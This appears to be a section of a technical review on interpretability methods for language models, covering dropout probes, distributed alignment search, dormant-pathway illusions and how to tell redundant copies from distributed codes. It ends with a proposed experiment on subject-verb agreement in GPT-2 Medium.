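### Probes that read only one copy

Some methods edit the information instead of erasing it. They start with a probe, a small network trained to predict a property from a model's activations. Researchers then adjust the activations until the probe's prediction changes and check whether the model's output changes to match. If it doesn't, the model may not use the property, or the probe may have relied on a copy that the model doesn't use.

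*When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this problem with an activation vector that has two identical halves, each containing the full grammatical structure of a sentence. The probe learns to read the second half, while the model uses the first. Editing the vector to change the probe's answer alters only the second half, so the model's output stays the same and the model appears not to use syntax.

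One solution is the dropout probe, which has an extra layer that hides a random subset of the activations during training. A probe that relied on one copy of the information would fail whenever that copy was hidden, so training favours probes that read all the copies. Edits based on such a probe should then change every copy, including the one the model uses.

Tucker and colleagues first checked whether real models encode syntax redundantly. They used BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, and versions of it trained further on other tasks. They split each token's 768 activations in layer 4 into two halves and estimated how much information each half contained about the token's depth in the sentence's parse tree. In the original BERT, the halves contained 2.2 and 2.6 nats, and the whole vector contained 2.7. If the halves had held entirely different information, the total would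 have been 4.8 nats. The other versions they measured gave similar results.

This is good evidence of overlap, but a distributed code would pass the same test. In the toy code with 36 noisy neurons, any 18 of them favour the correct verb about 92% of the time, compared with 98% for all 36. So each half contains much of the same information, even though no neuron holds a copy of it. The test also measures only what the activations contain, so it can't identify which parts of them the model uses.

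To test whether BERT uses the syntactic information that probes find, the researchers edited its activations for ambiguous sentences. In "The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall", the missing word is singular if "the dog" begins a new clause and can be plural if the man saw both the girl and the dog. Edits based on probes that read each word's depth in the parse tree had little or no effect on BERT's predictions when the probes were trained without dropout. These edits shifted the predictions between singular and plural much more when dropout hid 40% of the activations during probe training. Edits based on probes that read the distance between words in the tree worked even without dropout.

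Earlier work found no evidence that a version of BERT trained to answer questions used syntax. Experiments with dropout probes did find some, although the effects were smaller for some types of ambiguity. The researchers also gave this model questions such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?", where only the verb's number shows which noun is meant. Editing the model's activations to match the correct parse improved its answers.

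In two versions trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, no edit in the main test changed the predicted probabilities by more than 1%, at any dropout rate. Both models answered "follows" to every prompt in that test, so it may have required little use of syntax. But one of them was 99% accurate on a different set of sentences, and edits made no significant difference there either. The method can therefore produce negative results, which are more credible when dropout has made redundancy a less likely explanation.

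Dropout addresses only one cause of false negatives. Lepori and colleagues studied an arithmetic model that used the values a² and −b², and edited its activations using ordinary probes for those values. Every edit changed the probe's answer, but only about 1% changed the model's output to the matching value. They suggest that the edits worked like adversarial examples, exploiting quirks of the probe without giving the model a meaningful new value. They didn't test dropout probes, so it is unclear whether dropout would have helped.

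### Swapping number along a learned direction

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Yao and colleagues used on Pythia-1b's main head, chooses what to edit by its effect on the model's output, so it doesn't depend on a probe. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, give the formula for a swap. Let u(A) and u(B) be the model's activation vectors for "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" at the same layer and position, and let v be a direction of length 1. The swap gives the singular sentence the plural sentence's value along v:

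new u(A) = u(A) + (u(B) · v − u(A) · v) × v

The rest of the model then runs as usual. DAS keeps the model's weights frozen and adjusts v so that the swap makes "are" as likely as possible in singular sentences and "is" as likely as possible in plural ones. Researchers then test v on sentences not used in the search. If one direction isn't enough, they can swap several at once.

The standard score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model gives the output that the researchers' hypothesis predicts. For agreement, the hypothesis is that the subject's number determines the verb form. In Lepori and colleagues' arithmetic model, a version of DAS scored 98% and 99% for a² and −b², and 1% for a + b and a − b. It separated the variables the model used from those it didn't more clearly than erasure had.

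Suppose the toy model's two copies occupy different coordinates, with values (1, 1) for a plural subject and (−1, −1) for a singular one. A probe can read number perfectly from the first coordinate alone. But replacing only that coordinate in the plural sentence with its singular value gives (−1, 1), which leaves the two verbs tied. Swapping along the diagonal changes both copies and moves the gap between the verbs from 3.6 to −3.6. DAS searches for the largest effect on the verb, so it should find the diagonal.

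A successful swap in the residual stream would be strong evidence that the model has a number variable, especially if the direction also works for nouns and verbs left out of the search. It wouldn't show how many components write that variable. To find out, researchers could measure how much each component adds along v and ablate the strongest contributors together. These measurements could also supply the starting set that conditional co-ablation needs.

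Another experiment would repeat the swap in later layers. If a swap in layer 7 only weakens the preference for the original verb, but repeating it after every later block reverses the preference, then later components must be supplying the original grammatical number again. Those components could be copies, shares or backups.

### Can a swap work through a dormant pathway?

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that a swap can change the output even when the model doesn't normally use the swapped direction. Suppose an MLP block has two neurons. Neuron 1 is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but nothing later in the model responds to it. Neuron 2 would promote "are" if it were active, but it is 0 for both kinds of subject. The activations are (1, 0) for the plural sentence and (−1, 0) for the singular one, and neither affects the verb.

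Swapping the plural value into the singular sentence along the diagonal, (1, 1)/√2, adds (1, 1) to (−1, 0), which gives (0, 1). This activates neuron 2, which neither sentence activates on its own, and makes "are" more likely. The sentences differ in neuron 1, but the swap changes the prediction through neuron 2. Makelov and colleagues call neuron 1's direction causally disconnected and neuron 2's dormant.

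They found a direction like this in GPT-2 Small on the task with names, in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the known circuit. They found others in a task about facts, and they argue that such directions probably exist in every MLP layer between two communicating components. They also used DAS to find a direction that further experiments confirmed the model uses, so they don't reject the method altogether. They think swaps in the residual stream are less likely to mislead.

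Their test divides v into a part that the MLP's output weights pass on and a part that they map to zero, then repeats the swap using only the first part. In the example, only neuron 2's direction remains. Both sentences have the value 0 along it, so the swap changes nothing, which shows that the original effect was an illusion in Makelov and colleagues' sense.

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and argue that this test can rule out directions that do carry the signal. They use a network that copies its input x through three neurons with the values x, 0 and x. The output is twice neuron 2 plus neuron 3, so neuron 3 carries the signal. Swapping its value from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Swapping only the part of its direction that affects the output changes it to just 1.8, so the test would count neuron 3 as an illusion.

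However, the 1.8 comes from using that part of the direction at its reduced length of about 0.45. Rescaled to a length of 1, as the swap formula requires, it moves the output all the way to 5, and neuron 3 passes. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the supposed illusion larger, but the arithmetic gives the opposite result. Their example therefore doesn't refute the test. They are still right that activations can vary in ways that later weights ignore, so a useful direction may include some of that variation.

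They also question how much effect the directions in GPT-2 Small had. Swaps in the MLP layers produced the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, whereas the model solves 91.6% of the prompts without swaps. Makelov and colleagues had mainly measured the fall in the logit difference, which can be substantial even when the same name keeps the higher logit.

A dormant pathway is easy to mistake for redundancy because, in both cases, ablating the component changes nothing but swapping along a learned direction affects the verb. Swapping the component's whole output can tell them apart. In the two-neuron example, a full swap replaces (−1, 0) with (1, 0) and leaves the verb prediction unchanged. In the toy model with two copies, fully swapping one copy reduces the gap from 3.6 to 0. A dormant pathway counts as a backup only if removing the main route is enough to activate it.

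### Telling copies from a distributed code

Erasure and DAS can both show that a model uses a variable without showing whether each component holds a full copy of it or part of a distributed code. Two studies of unusual transformers illustrate this problem and a possible solution.

Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, gave a quarter of the parameter budget in each MLP block to units that perform explicit logical operations. Each operation combines two values between 0 and 1:

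A and B = A × B

A and not B = A × (1 − B)

One unit in the first layer distinguished common function words and punctuation from content words. Ablating it changed the model's loss by less than 0.001 nats. Removing the corresponding direction from the layer's output increased the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same length. For a unit that detected sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228. Oskin concludes that many units carry each feature, so ablating one badly understates the feature's importance.

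The ratios don't measure the absolute damage, and removing a random direction may do very little. The result also doesn't distinguish copies from a distributed code, since removing the direction would remove either.

Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, tried to separate them in a later model. Ablating any single unit that computed "A and B" typically had almost no effect, but ablating all of these units throughout the model raised the loss by 0.65 nats. Oskin then tested the units one layer at a time:

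1. Record what the layer's "A and B" units together add to the residual stream for each token.
2. Ablate all of these units and measure the increase in loss.
3. Add back an approximation of their output that uses only r independent patterns.
4. Increase r until most of the lost performance returns.

In the first layer, four patterns restored 95% of the effect. About 180 units computed versions of each pattern, and each pattern had a correlation above 0.9 with the activation of a single unit. In layers 9 and 10, restoring the effect took about 256 patterns, and the best single units had correlations of only 0.4 to 0.7. Oskin therefore describes the early units as copies and the later ones as a distributed code.

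The number of patterns alone can't establish that the later features were distributed, because a layer with 256 unrelated features, each held by one unit, would also need 256 patterns. The weak correlations do suggest it. For agreement, the count would be even less informative, because two copies of the subject's number and 36 noisy neurons could all write along the same direction.

The correlations would be more useful. In the toy model, each copy has a correlation of 1 with the total number signal, while each neuron in the distributed code has a correlation of about 0.35 if half the subjects are singular and half plural.

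Oskin also found that one pattern accounted for 74% to 90% of the variation in the units' activity in every layer. Yet in layer 10, the strongest pattern restored only 3.7% of the lost performance. A search for the subject's number should therefore rank directions by their effect on the verb, not by how much activations vary along them.

These models differ from GPT-2 Medium in ways that could affect redundancy. They have 125 million parameters, and each result comes from a single training run. The later model uses bounded values in its attention heads as well as its MLP blocks, and Oskin trained it with penalties that push units towards clear on-or-off responses. When Oskin added a penalty for correlated units, a concept that had involved a group of typically 562 units could be edited through one unit, with no loss of overall quality. Oskin thinks ordinary transformers probably have similar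 redundancy, but these experiments measured general word prediction in modified models, not agreement in ordinary ones.

### A proposed design for GPT-2 Medium

A test of GPT-2 Medium could combine these methods. The test sentences should include every combination of singular and plural subjects and distractors equally often. If every distractor differed in number from its subject, erasing the subject's number would also erase the distractor's.

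The design has four interventions:

- **Single ablation.** Mean-ablate one candidate component, with an equal number of singular and plural subjects in the reference set.
- **Joint ablation.** Ablate two candidate circuits together, one in the attention block of layer 7 and one in the attention block of layer 18. Lepori and colleagues saw small drops in accuracy when they removed the neurons their search had selected in each of these blocks. Then add components from other blocks, starting with those that write most strongly along the number direction.
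- **Restoration.** Replace the subject noun's vector with the average of its singular and plural versions, so that the run contains no information about number. Then copy in one component's output from the intact run.
- **Erasure.** Erase number at every token position from layer 7 onwards, using an eraser fitted on half of the nouns and tested on the other half.

The eraser must leave the directions that separate verb forms such as "is" and "are" untouched. Any model that gets agreement right favours "are" after plural subjects, so this preference near the output also indicates the subject's number. Erasing the preference would reduce the gap to 0 even in a model with no general number variable.

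The entries below are predictions, not results. They use the toy model's intact gap of 3.6 and leave out the distractor's effect. "Chance" means the model gets half the verbs right.

**Proposed design: predicted agreement gap and accuracy in GPT-2 Medium**

| Arrangement | Single ablation | Joint ablation (layers 7 and 18, then wider sets) | Restoring one component | Erasing number at all later layers |
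|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copies | Gap 3.6; accuracy unchanged | No change until the last copy goes, then gap 0 and chance | Gap 3.6 and correct verb from any copy | Gap 0; chance |
| Additive shares | Gap 2.4; accuracy unchanged | Gap 1.2, then 0; accuracy falls only at the end | Gap 1.2; correct verb | Gap 0; chance |
| Backup path | Gap 3.6, or about 2.5 with 70% recovery; accuracy unchanged | Gap 0 and chance once both paths go | Primary: gap 3.6 and correct verb. Backup: gap 0 and chance | Gap 0; chance |
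| Distributed code | Gap falls by under 3%; accuracy almost unchanged | Gap falls steadily; accuracy falls slowly at first | Gap 0.1; 63% correct from one neuron | Gap 0; chance |
| Compact circuit missed by the search | No change for the components tested | No change until the set includes the circuit, then gap 0 and chance | Tested components: gap 0 and chance. Missed circuit: gap 3.6 and correct verb | Gap 0; chance |
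| No subject-number variable | Small average fall in gap and accuracy, larger for some nouns | Gap and accuracy fall at different points for different nouns | Positive gap and correct verb for some nouns only | Gap and accuracy mostly survive |

Ablating a single component gives the least information. The gap between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect verb forms stays the same if the component has redundant copies, but also if the ablation missed the circuit. If the code is distributed, the gap shrinks too little to detect reliably. The effect is easy to see only when the component contributed its own share of the gap, and then it shows up only in the size of the gap.

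In joint ablation, full copies and a missed circuit again look alike, because in both cases the gap stays flat and then collapses. To tell them apart, researchers can restore everything and ablate only the last component they had added to the ablation. The gap will stay at 3.6 if that component was one of several copies, but will fall to 0 again if it was the missed circuit.

The circuits in layers 7 and 18 could also form a chain, with the later one passing on what the earlier one supplies. If so, removing both should do less damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone, unlike with copies or shares.

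Restoring one component distinguishes copies from shares because a copy brings back more of the gap. With a distractor, the difference also shows up in accuracy. If "cabinet" pulls the prediction towards "is" by 1.5, restoring one copy leaves a gap of 2.1 in favour of "are", while restoring one share leaves a gap of −0.3, so the model predicts the wrong verb. Restoration also distinguishes copies from a backup path, since the inactive backup has nothing to restore. This is denoising, but the corrupted run has no number rather than the opposite number. With the opposite number, restoring one of two copies would produce only a tie.

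Erasure is the main test of whether the model has a subject-number variable at all. Separate associations between particular nouns and verb forms could survive it, because the eraser removes one shared direction and leaves most of what identifies each noun. All the other arrangements depend on number, so erasure should reduce the gap to 0 under any of them. After erasure, the model might follow the distractor's number in sentences that have one, so researchers should report accuracy separately for matching and opposite-number distractors.

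Every experiment needs to measure both the average gap and accuracy. The average gap is 2.4 whether researchers remove one of three shares or 12 of the 36 neurons in the distributed code, so they can distinguish these cases only by accuracy. They still need the average gap because they can't distinguish a lost share from a lost copy by accuracy alone.

Ablating only whole blocks would not distinguish shares from a distributed code, because each block could contain either one reliable signal or many unreliable ones. Researchers would have to test individual neurons or small groups to tell which. A compact circuit spread thinly over several blocks would also look like a set of shares.

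Copies and backups are hard to tell apart when a backup is already partly active in the intact model, as many of the backup heads for names are. A model may also combine several arrangements. For example, Pythia-1b has one dominant route for agreement and some weaker ones, so it doesn't match any single row of the table.

If erasure makes the gap collapse but no joint ablation does, the model has a number variable whose source is still unknown. The source could be one circuit that the researchers never ablated, or another copy outside every set they tried.

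If agreement survives erasure, the model may have no number variable, or it may represent number in a nonlinear form that the eraser can't remove. Researchers could test for such a form by training a nonlinear probe on the erased activations. If the probe couldn't predict number for new nouns, the case for absence would be stronger. If it could, researchers would still have to show that the model uses this information, since nonlinear probes can also recover variables that a model doesn't use.
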